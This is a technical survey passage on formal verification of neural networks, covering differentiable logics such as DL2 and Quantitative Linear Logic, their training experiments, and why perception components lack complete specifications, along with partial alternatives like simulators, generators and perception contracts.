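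In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues combined these losses with their search over boxes that have separate fixed limits for each input. When a precondition combines several such limits, "and" becomes the overlap of two regions, "or" their union, and "not" the complement of a region. The precondition that an intruder is almost directly behind the aircraft, with θ ≥ 3.10 or θ ≤ −3.10, therefore gives two separate boxes. Flinkow and colleagues report that the method was effective on a glider drone controller, a network that outputs numbers instead of choosing a class. The method can't handle a condition that relates two inputs, such as "the intruder is slower than the aircraft", because the limit on one input then depends on the other.

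### Five sets of rules

There are several alternatives to DL2. Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1, and the network is trained to raise it. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) starts from the margins of signal temporal logic (STL) and replaces the minimum that stands for "and". The most recent alternative is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested in training in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*.

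In the table, u and v are the values of the statements φ and ψ, and p is a positive number that the user chooses.

| | DL2 | Gödel (fuzzy) | Product (fuzzy) | STL variant | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" is | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive | 0 or less |
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 1 if a ≤ b, else 2b/(a + b) | as Gödel | b − a | a − b |
| φ and ψ | u + v | min(u, v) | uv | average weighted towards the smaller | (1/p) log(e^(pu) + e^(pv)) |
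| φ or ψ | uv | max(u, v) | u + v − uv | from "and" and "not" | −(1/p) log(e^(−pu) + e^(−pv)) |
| not φ | inequalities only | 1 if u = 0, else 0 | as Gödel | −u | −u |
| φ implies ψ | "not φ, or ψ" | 1 if u ≤ v, else v | 1 if u ≤ v, else v/u | none | v − u |

The fuzzy comparison, given here for positive a and b, comes from *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Fuzzy logics had no inequalities between real numbers, so these had to be added and the result scaled to between 0 and 1.

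Implication in QLL is stricter than usual, which can mislead an engineer. If φ has loss u and ψ has loss v, "φ implies ψ" has loss v − u. A loss of zero or less counts as true, so the implication is true only when ψ is at least as true as φ. For example, if φ has a loss of −3 and ψ a loss of −1, both are true, but "φ implies ψ" has a loss of 2 and counts as false. An engineer who wants the usual meaning has to write "not φ, or ψ".

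### Where the gradient goes

Suppose "and" joins two requirements with losses of 2.0 and 0.1. The formula for "and" decides how much of the training effort each receives:

| "And" as | Combined loss | Gradient for the loss of 2.0 | Gradient for the loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| sum (DL2) | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| log-sum-exp, p = 1 (QLL) | 2.14 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| log-sum-exp, p = 5 (QLL) | 2.00 | 0.99993 | 0.00007 |

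With the maximum, reducing the smaller loss has no effect on the combined loss until the larger one has fallen to 0.1. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this shadowing. The sum weights both losses equally, although one requirement is 20 times further from being met. Log-sum-exp gives most of the gradient to the larger loss and some to the smaller one, and it approaches the maximum as its parameter p grows.

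Training can stall when "and" is translated into fuzzy logic. Fischer and colleagues give the example of an earlier system that computes "and" as max(u + v − 1, 0), where u and v are the degrees of truth of the two conditions. If both are 0.2, the result is 0 and small changes leave it at 0, so the gradient gives training no direction. The DL2 loss for requiring both numbers to equal 1 is 0.8 + 0.8, and minimizing it pushes both numbers up.

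An "and" is shadow-lifting if making any one part truer always makes the whole truer. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who introduced the term, require this only at points where all parts have the same non-zero value. Later papers tend to require it everywhere, and under that stricter definition the STL variant is not shadow-lifting. Its formula gives each part a weight that shrinks exponentially as the part's margin rises above the smallest one. With one margin fixed at −1 and the formula's sharpness parameter set to 1, raising the other margin from −1 to 2 first lifts the combined margin from −1 to about −0.83 and then lowers it to −0.95, so improving a requirement that already holds can reduce the combined margin.

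Varnai and Dimarogonas accepted this dip because they proved that any formula with all six properties they wanted must have one. They tested the formula on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions at least once every four seconds, with 25 runs per setting. The smoother signal sped up learning, and training reached a satisfying path 20–25% faster than with the ordinary minimum. But a smoother signal can also lead to the wrong solution. When the robot started without any guidance towards a good route, only 60% of the runs found a feasible solution, compared with 84% for the minimum.

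### Why no "and" has every desirable property

Logicians expect "and" to be idempotent, so that "φ and φ" has the same value as φ, and associative, so that brackets make no difference. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that no operation on the real numbers can have both properties and also be shadow-lifting.

The argument is short. Write ∘ for the operation on losses and compare (2 ∘ 2) ∘ 1 with (2 ∘ 1) ∘ 1. In the second expression, one loss has dropped from 2 to 1, so a shadow-lifting operation must give a smaller result. But idempotence turns 2 ∘ 2 into 2, so the first expression equals 2 ∘ 1. Associativity turns the second into 2 ∘ (1 ∘ 1), which idempotence also reduces to 2 ∘ 1. The two results are equal, which is a contradiction. (With the narrower definition of shadow-lifting, the same argument works for very small changes.)

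Every logic therefore has to give something up:

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| DL2 and product | no | yes | yes |
| STL variant | yes | no | where all parts are equal |
| QLL | up to (log 2)/p | yes | yes |

Without idempotence, repeating a requirement changes the training. In DL2, an engineer who includes the same requirement twice, perhaps by merging two documents, unknowingly doubles its weight. In QLL, repeating a requirement adds (log 2)/p to its loss, which is 0.69 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 5. Without associativity, "A and B and C" can train a network differently from "(A and B) and C", although every verifier treats them as the same property.

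Because mistakes in such definitions are common, Affeldt and colleagues encoded DL2, the STL variant and four fuzzy logics in the proof assistant Rocq, and published a first version in 2024. They found errors in their own earlier pen-and-paper results, where the scaling of the fuzzy comparisons had seemed too obvious to prove. They also found that the original proof of shadow-lifting for the STL variant was incomplete, and supplied the missing cases. The 2026 version adds proofs that the STL variant approaches the minimum as its sharpness grows, and a sound set of proof rules for DL2. The overview table that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2025 swaps DL2's "and" and "or". It gives "and" as a product, which would make a conjunction count as true as soon as one of its parts is.

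These machine-checked proofs concern the translation rules. They don't show that a network trained with the rules satisfies anything.

### What a low loss proves

Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula is true for the given input and weights. The theorem does not relate the size of a nonzero loss to how badly the formula fails. A loss of 0.01 can come from one inequality that fails by 0.01, or from an "or" in which one part fails by 10 and the other by 0.001.

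Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider the result of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. That description of the loss is fair for the average over a whole data set, which training minimises, but the DL2 loss on a single input is exactly zero whenever every inequality holds.

In the limit of infinite p, QLL losses behave like the margins of signal temporal logic with the sign reversed, and a formula is true exactly when its loss is zero or less. Training uses a finite p, for which this equivalence fails. Log-sum-exp is always larger than the maximum, so the loss for "and" can be positive even when both requirements hold, which is a cautious error. The loss for "or" can be negative even when neither holds. For example, if two violated requirements each have a loss of 0.5, joining them with "or" gives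 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for p = 1. For p = 5 the result is 0.36, which correctly indicates a violation.

Capucci and colleagues give the intermediate values a meaning by changing what counts as a proof. In ordinary logic, a statement either has a proof or doesn't. In their system, each proof has a numerical validity, and the provability of a statement is the highest validity that its proofs can reach or approach. The axioms record the network's outputs and the correct labels at one input. Their adequacy theorem states that

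e^(−loss) = the provability of the specification

A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and the loss of 2.14 from the earlier example corresponds to a provability of 0.12. Every reduction in the loss makes the specification more provable, which gives a logical reason for minimising it. Provability is not a probability, since it exceeds 1 when the loss is negative. Part of the result follows from the paper's definition of the degree to which a network satisfies a specification, which is e^(−loss). The theorem adds that the rules of proof lead to the same number.

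The theorem covers only propositional specifications, which contain no "for all" over infinitely many inputs. It therefore applies to each x separately, and the search for the worst x remains outside the logic. If the search misses a violation, the loss is low and the theorem holds for the input the search found, but the network still violates its specification. Capucci and colleagues want to add quantifiers in later work. Flinkow and colleagues describe a related gap as the biggest limitation of their 2026 paper. They have no bound that would let them infer the truth of the specification from the value of the loss, so a verifier still has to check whether the specification holds.

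### The 2026 experiments

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, the STL variant and four fuzzy logics, then verified them with Marabou. The networks have two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. They are far too small for competitive accuracy, but verifying them still took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four. Each result is an average over five training runs, and Marabou had 30 seconds for each image. In every run, the logical loss contributed a gradient half as large as the prediction loss did.

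The first property is classification robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when every pixel can change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. For changes of up to 0.1, a picture of a garment must score higher as that garment than as any kind of footwear, and a picture of footwear must score higher as that kind of footwear than as any garment, so the network may mistake a shirt for a coat but not for a sandal. The third uses photographs of dice and requires the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces.

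| Property | Training | Accuracy | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MNIST | ordinary | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 97.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| | STL variant | 97.7% | 0% | 4.0% |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 96.1% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing and footwear | ordinary | 87.4% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 86.9% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | STL variant | 87.0% | 28.4% | 34.4% |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 84.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
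| Opposite faces, dice | ordinary | 83.8% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 83.7% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | STL variant | 82.9% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 82.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

All four fuzzy logics also scored zero on MNIST robustness. QLL scored 46.0% there, and DL2 would reach only 36.8% even if all its undecided cases turned out to be true. But the standard deviation of QLL's score is 23.2 percentage points, so a single training run could give a very different result. The 97.4% for clothing and footwear is the best of four settings of p and came with a three-point drop in accuracy. The lowest of the four, 87.2%, is still far above DL2. On the dice, every logic did badly, and DL2 did worse than ordinary training.

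The choice of logic also affects testing. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network with Gödel logic and attacked it with a search based on the same logic. The network withstood the attack on 94.7% of the MNIST pictures. When the search was based on QLL, it withstood the attack on only 0.3%, and the verifier could not prove the specification for any picture. A developer who uses the same weak loss for training and testing can get a good test score for a network that is easy to break.

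It is less clear why QLL does better. Shadow-lifting can't be the whole explanation, since product logic has it too and training with it led to no verified MNIST pictures. Strong classification robustness only requires the correct class to score above a threshold, so its formula contains no "and" or "or". QLL and the STL variant then produce the same loss, and both reached 93.4% on MNIST, compared with 24.2% for DL2. The difference comes from how they translate the inequality. DL2's loss is flat once the score reaches the threshold, while the other two losses keep falling as the margin grows. The search for bad inputs in these experiments maximises the loss of the property itself, so it also has no gradient to follow in the flat region. The original DL2 method searches with the negated property and might have done better.

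On MNIST robustness, where "and" joins the comparisons with the other digits, the STL variant fell to zero and QLL did not, so the connectives seem to matter as well. Flinkow and colleagues say that their experiments cannot fully separate the two effects. They also didn't compare these logics with plain adversarial training or certified training, both of which target this kind of robustness directly. The results are good evidence that QLL works better than rival differentiable logics on small networks, but they don't show that a differentiable logic is the best way to train for robustness. The advantage of differentiable logics is with properties that have no specialised training method, such as the one about clothing.

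### Building the constraint into the network

A developer can also change the network so that it cannot violate the property. To enforce properties A and B, it is enough to add a final step to the two-input network:

new output = min(max(y, 0), 1.5)

Both properties now hold for every input, whatever the weights, so no verifier is needed. The output at (1, 1) drops from 2 to 1.5. Outputs that were already acceptable do not change, whereas the repair that set both weights to 0.75 reduced every output by a quarter.

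Flinkow and colleagues list several published layers that enforce logical constraints in this way, including CCN+ and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer. Newer layers also handle constraints whose permitted outputs have gaps, such as "y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 1". Combining a layer with a logical loss can help because the clipping step has zero slope wherever it is active. The prediction loss then provides no gradient to correct the unclipped output, but a logical loss on that output still does.

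The guarantee covers only properties that a layer can enforce on one output at a time. Local robustness compares the outputs for different inputs, so the entire network has to be designed for it, as SortNet is. Monotonicity also needs a special design, the simplest of which is to allow only non-negative weights, so that a ReLU network can never lower its output when an input rises. But such a network can compute only convex functions, whose value halfway between two inputs is never more than the average of the values at those inputs. The original two-input network is monotonic, as the earlier proof showed, but non-negative weights cannot reproduce it because it returns 1 at (0, 1), 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at the midpoint, where a convex function could return at most 0.5.

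## Why perception has no complete specification

Verification, retraining and output layers that enforce a constraint all start from a written formula. For perception components, the networks that turn camera pictures and other sensor data into statements about the world, engineers can't write the most important formula, for example one that defines which pictures show a pedestrian.

### The argument

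Suppose an engineer wants a complete specification of a pedestrian detector f. The argument that nobody can write one has four steps:

1. A correct detector answers "yes" exactly when there is a pedestrian in front of the camera.
2. The detector receives only pixels, so a specification of the network has to say which arrangements of pixels require a "yes".
3. Nobody knows a formula over pixels that does this.
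4. Nobody can therefore write the requirement as a precondition and a postcondition.

The specification would have to look like this:

for all x: pedestrian(x) ⇔ f(x) = "yes"

Everything in it has an exact meaning except "pedestrian".

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of specifying perception with a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They called writing specifications for AI components "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues makes the same point about any network whose task mimics human perception. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, had already described object recognition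 as "underspecified" because developers have only samples of the right behaviour, which would also be true for a detector written by hand.

The argument doesn't rule out partial specifications. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that if pedestrians are always under 9 feet tall, a system can discard any "pedestrian" taller than that.

### Would a formula make learning unnecessary?

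In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues add that a method for finding the pedestrians in every picture without error would already solve the original problem.

A specification doesn't always give a method for doing the task. The specification of sorting is short, but trying every order of 20 items until one satisfies it could take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts. A detector has only two possible answers, so if a computer can evaluate the formula for "pedestrian", the formula is itself a perfect detector. A developer might still train a network because it is smaller or faster, as with the ACAS Xu lookup table, but could use the formula to label the training pictures.

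### Is the obstacle one of principle or of length?

There are finitely many digital pictures of a given size. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer for each of them, the list of all the "yes" pictures is a complete definition, but it is far too long to write.

There are also short formulas over pixels, such as trained networks, and a good one is nearly right. But nobody knows how to show that such a formula is right about pictures no one has looked at. Even if a developer trained a perfect detector by luck, there would be no specification to prove it correct against.

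A complete specification over pixels is also impossible in principle, because pixels don't determine the scene. A pedestrian and a life-size photograph of one on the side of a bus can produce the same picture. The correct answers differ, but a function of the pixels must give the same answer for both.

Spanfelner and colleagues describe a simpler case that ended up in court. Airbag designers had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. A controller can provably satisfy "open when the acceleration exceeds the threshold" and still open at the wrong time. Spanfelner and colleagues expect better sensors to reduce such confusions but not to eliminate them. The first step of the argument therefore requires more than any detector can deliver, and a realistic specification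 could require only the best reading of the picture.

### Another network as the definition

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes to let a second network supply the missing definition. In its example, a network f drives a car from camera pictures, and a network g recognises stop signs. The requirement to brake for stop signs becomes

for all x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

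This is a proper specification, with a definite truth value. A proof of it shows that f brakes whenever g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign covered in snow, the property doesn't constrain f, and the proof remains valid even if f drives past. The paper therefore describes training g on different data from f as crucial for avoiding systematic errors. Using different data makes shared mistakes less likely, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

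Counterexamples are also hard to interpret. A verifier searches all arrangements of pixels, so it may return meaningless noise that g wrongly classifies as a stop sign. In that case f's output (not braking) is correct, but a person has to inspect the image to know that.

This guarantees that two networks agree in one direction. How far the guarantee applies to real stop signs depends on the accuracy of g, which developers can measure only on a finite test set.

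### People as the standard

If a person has to judge the counterexamples, perhaps human judgement should be the specification, but that requires people to agree. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had 40 people label handwritten digits. The evaluators were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. They agreed less on digits that the researchers had altered to resemble other digits. The researchers counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new one, so the verdict on some pictures depends on that threshold.

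Street scenes are harder to specify than digits. For example, whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian is partly a matter of convention. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, cite evidence that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that people also need examples.

A specification could accommodate disagreement by requiring a particular answer only for pictures on which, say, 95% of people agree, and allowing any answer for the rest. The greater difficulty is that a verifier needs a formula that covers all pictures, and people judge them only one at a time.

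A labelled training set records human judgement for a finite number of pictures. Salay and Czarnecki reject it as a substitute for a specification because it is necessarily incomplete, may not represent the possible inputs, and may contain too few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Training also fits the network to these examples, so agreement with them is not independent evidence that the network is correct. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that if the samples are the specification, any program that handles them correctly counts as correct, even if it violates the safety goals.

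### Specifying the whole system instead

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues answered their own argument by suggesting that a formal specification of the component may be unnecessary if engineers precisely specify the behaviour of the whole system. They thought an approximate "likely specification", inferred from examples of behaviour, could be enough for testing the component.

As the emergency brake example showed, this works for stating the requirement and for testing in a simulator. But a proof needs a model of the environment that includes the pictures the camera delivers in each scene. The engineer no longer has to define "pedestrian" in the requirement, but still has to describe in the environment model what pedestrians can look like. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran into this problem with the taxiing aircraft.

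Nor does the reply help with a program that sorts holiday photographs, which, like the loan network, is not part of a larger machine.

### The pictures that can occur

Even with a perfect definition of "pedestrian", we could not specify which inputs "for all x" should cover. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but that few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones.

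Researchers call the inputs that a network will encounter in operation the data manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and the name reflects the idea that realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. A handwritten 7 varies in slant, thickness and a limited number of other features. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only inputs on the manifold, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour elsewhere. Nobody can define the manifold, so specifications usually cover a small ball around each training image instead.

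For a 28-by-28 greyscale picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, it is easy to calculate how much a ball covers. With a radius of 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can move by 0.1 in either direction, so it stays within an interval of length 0.2 at most. The ball therefore fills at most

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the pixel space. Balls around 60,000 training images, the number in MNIST, together fill at most about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of it.

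These tiny numbers prove little on their own, because nearly all of the pixel space is noise. The balls also leave out realistic pictures, which matters more. Shifting a sharp black-and-white 7 sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edges of its strokes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is ten times the radius. A proof about the ball doesn't cover the shifted 7, or a 7 in somebody else's handwriting.

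In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make a fairer comparison by measuring how much of the manifold's immediate neighbourhood the balls cover, using straight-line distance. If the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space, and the training points lie on a grid just dense enough for balls of radius ε to cover the sheet, their formula implies that the balls contain at most about π/d of the volume within ε of the sheet. For d = 784, this is about 0.4%.

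Because 782 directions lead away from the sheet, almost all of the nearby space lies at nearly the full distance ε from it. A ball around a training point reaches that far only close to the perpendicular through its centre. A network could therefore be correct on the entire sheet and provably robust around every training point, yet have no guarantee for more than 99% of slightly altered inputs. Real training sets rarely cover the manifold even this well, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that with training sets of realistic size, the balls cover almost none of the manifold's neighbourhood.

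### Robust but wrong

The usual requirement inside the balls is local robustness. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture satisfies this requirement for every radius. Classification robustness excludes this detector, but it assumes that every picture in the ball has the same correct label.

That assumption can be false. A 3 and a 5 drawn in faint pencil might have a brightness of 0.45 for the strokes and 0.55 for the paper. People can read both, yet changing each pixel by at most 0.1 turns one into the other. Classification robustness with a radius of 0.1 requires the network to classify the second picture as a 5, because that is its label, and also as a 3, because it lies in the ball around the first. No network can do both, so even a network that classifies both digits correctly violates the specification.

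Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary MNIST digits. In one case, changing only 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also examined a network proven to label 87% of test pictures correctly and to keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers edited 50 test pictures by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. The network's labels matched those of human evaluators on only 12% of the edited pictures. On 100 pictures altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label, which is no longer right for many of these pictures.

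Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among the program's alterations of up to 0.4 that changed people's answer, a network without robustness training agreed with people on 51%, while one of the robust networks agreed on 8%.

A smaller radius helps, because a change as slight as 2/255 will rarely alter the correct label. But no single radius suits every change. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with imperceptible random noise. Both are equally far from the original in straight-line distance, but a classifier should change its answer only for the pineapple.

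Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of distance that would solve this problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some measure, two pictures with the same correct label were always closer together than two with different labels. A developer could then keep one labelled example of each digit and classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

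### The same problem in text

*VERIFAI* lists conversing in natural language among the perceptual tasks that are extremely difficult, if not impossible, to specify formally. A language network first converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and no known formula over those numbers defines what a sentence means.

In text, as in pictures, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the meaning changes. "This dose is safe for children" and "This dose is not safe for children" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "Under-twelves can take this amount without risk" shares hardly any words with the first sentence but means nearly the same. A network that evaluates medical advice should change its answer for the second sentence and keep it for the third, so a limit on the number of changed words is the wrong precondition for its specification.

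If a developer measured the distance between embeddings instead of counting words, the specification would rely on the trained network that produces the embeddings to define meaning, just as the braking property relies on g to define a stop sign. The result about distances also applies, because a measure that always placed sentences with the same meaning closer together than sentences with different meanings would already sort sentences by meaning.

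Some requirements on text have exact definitions. A program can check that an answer has at most 200 words, or that a mathematical proof follows the rules of Lean. No comparable check exists for whether a summary is faithful to the original article.

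## Partial specifications for perception

An engineer who cannot define "pedestrian" in pixels can still state narrower requirements on a detector. Each requirement relies on a substitute for the missing definition, such as a simulator, a second network or a group of human test subjects, so the guarantee depends on how good the substitute is.

### Scenes instead of pixels

One option is to describe a picture by the scene behind it. Seshia and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name semantic robustness. A scene s is a list of quantities with a plain meaning, such as the positions of the cars and the brightness, and a renderer R turns it into a picture. The requirement is

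for all scenes s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Moving a car sideways by a few centimetres should then barely change the output, which a ball around the original picture could not express.

With yes-or-no answers, the formula has the same boundary problem as global robustness, for example when fog thickens in small steps until it hides a pedestrian.

The CAMUS framework of Girard-Satabin and colleagues avoids this by comparing the output with the scene itself. With g for the simulator and p for the perception network, the requirement is

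for all s: ‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ ε

The network has to recover at least the relevant simulator settings from the picture, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the settings already include their positions. The framework keeps perception separate from driving decisions, so a change in traffic law requires a new proof only for the decisions.

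Different scenes can produce the same picture, and a network gives the same estimate for each, so the tolerance ε cannot be arbitrarily small. The specification can be met only if the true values for any two such scenes differ by at most 2ε. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at 40 metres looks as wide as a car 2 metres wide at 44.4 metres. If nothing else in the picture tells them apart, no network can estimate both distances with an error below 2.2 metres. For the same reason, an engineer has to exclude scenes in which fog completely hides a pedestrian.

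Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem. The simulator draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black square, and the network must raise an alarm if any obstacle is in the bottom half. The general-purpose solver z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle there, taking 0.04 seconds for pictures of 3 by 3 pixels and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. Three other solvers timed out after an hour on the 7 by 7 pictures. The paper gives the number of possible pictures at that size as 19,650, which counts only those with at most three obstacles. A computer could try all of those, but the constraint the paper describes, that each pixel is black or white, allows about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pictures.

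The verifier needs a formula for the entire simulator, and the 2020 paper left realistic simulators, which would have thousands of settings or more, to future work. The framework also assumes that the simulated pictures look real and cover enough situations. The paper mentions a fatal crash in which a car's camera did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A verifier could find that combination without anyone having thought of it, but only if the simulator draws white trucks and bright skies accurately.

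### A generator in place of the camera

A neural network can imitate a renderer, and a verifier can handle it because it only adds more layers. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing camera. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

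They trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two "latent" numbers for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller produces a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The precondition is then easy to write as a range for each input.

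They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, used a verifier to bound the steering command in each cell, and followed the aircraft from cell to cell. They proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

A poor generator makes such a proof easier because the proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce, which could be as few as one for each position and heading. Katz and colleagues saw signs of this loss of variety in one of their generators. For each training picture, they used a verifier to find the nearest picture the generator could produce, and measured the distance between the two. This detects missing variety only relative to the training pictures, which all come from one 200-metre stretch of a single simulated runway.

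The pictures are also much simpler than what a camera records. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they were shrunk from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, or from 216,000 numbers to 128, and that a smaller network replaced the original generator.

This combined network was no longer a challenge for verifiers in 2026, when nine of them solved all 60 instances of the competition's taxiway benchmark, according to Ladner and colleagues. The benchmark's specification includes a range for the latent numbers, although these have no plain meaning. It limits them to between −0.8 and 0.8, whereas Katz and colleagues trained the generator on values from −1 to 1. That leaves out 36% of the latent square, and therefore some of the pictures the generator can produce.

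Two other benchmarks in the competition use generators:

- **cGAN.** The generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the request, much as in the CAMUS formula. The two best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. The two networks were trained together, so they may agree on a picture that would look wrong to a person.
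- **Distribution shift.** The generator slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the classifier must keep the correct label. Six verifiers solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover slanting as the generator learned it, and no other change in handwriting.

### Moving the camera

A detailed three-dimensional model of a room removes the need for a generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense point clouds of indoor scenes to test whether a classifier keeps the correct one of 20 labels while the camera moves slightly. It projects the room from every camera position in a small range, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gives the verifier the resulting box.

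The best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted six, but the camera movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. Covering one metre of movement with intervals extending 0.00001 metres in either direction would take 50,000 separate proofs, each for one room and one direction of movement.

The boxes are one reason the ranges are so small. A camera moving along a line can produce only a one-parameter family of pictures, but the box lets all 5,376 colour values vary independently. The box therefore contains pictures that no camera position could produce, and a larger movement adds many more.

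*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such pixel bounds for much larger movements, including a sideways shift of 10 centimetres. It represents a scene with Gaussian splats, a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software learns from photographs. The hardest step is deciding which blob is in front. If the camera position is uncertain, several blobs could be in front, and allowing for every order can make the upper bound on a pixel unrealistically white. The method compares each pair of blobs instead of sorting them, which keeps the bounds tighter, and it handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

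These bounds are only the precondition. A verifier still has to prove a property of the network for every image within them, which gets harder as the bounds widen. The proof would also depend on the splats matching the real room.

### Bounding the error

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois takes the requirement from the controller. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

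- **Correctness:** the system is safe if every estimate lies in M(x).
- **Conformance:** the real network's estimates do lie in M(x), under all the environmental conditions considered.

Take a car that is x metres from the centre of its lane. The network's estimate is x + e, where e is the error. The controller moves the car back by half the estimate, and then a gust pushes it by up to 1 metre in either direction. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre. Its next position is

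x − ½(x + e) + gust = ½x − ½e + gust

In the worst case this is ½|x| + ½|e| + 1 metres from the centre, which is at most 3 if

|e| ≤ 4 − |x|

The network can safely be wrong by up to 4 metres when the car is in the centre, but only by 1 metre at the edge. A single limit for all positions would have to be 1 metre, which would rule out some safe networks.

Correctness is an ordinary proof about a controller and a vehicle. Conformance depends on pictures, and engineers usually test it on samples. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a standard inequality. If a share q of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

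q − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, this requires about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A fresh test set would remove this objection.

Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the runway. Their algorithm first fits a contract for all lighting conditions and computes every state the aircraft could reach. If any lie outside the safe corridor, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fits the contract again. After 12 rounds it found a set of conditions in which any network that satisfies the contract lands the aircraft safely. The set excludes some ordinary daylight in which sun glare hides the runway markings, and includes some dim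 light in which the sun makes up for the darkness.

All 30 simulated landings inside this set were safe, while eight of ten outside it violated the requirement. For a drone that flies through a series of gates, all 20 flights inside the set were safe, while 19 of 20 outside it violated the requirement.

The theorem does not prove that the landings are safe, because it requires every estimate to satisfy the contract and the algorithm aimed for only 90%, or 70% for the drone. In the 30 landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. One landing left the set of states that the analysis had computed as reachable, although it stayed in the safe corridor. The evidence for the real network is therefore statistical, and 30 successes in 30 landings show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 90% of such landings succeed.

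The contract also assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the sample. Li and colleagues name changes in this distribution as a limitation.

### Using the contract in operation

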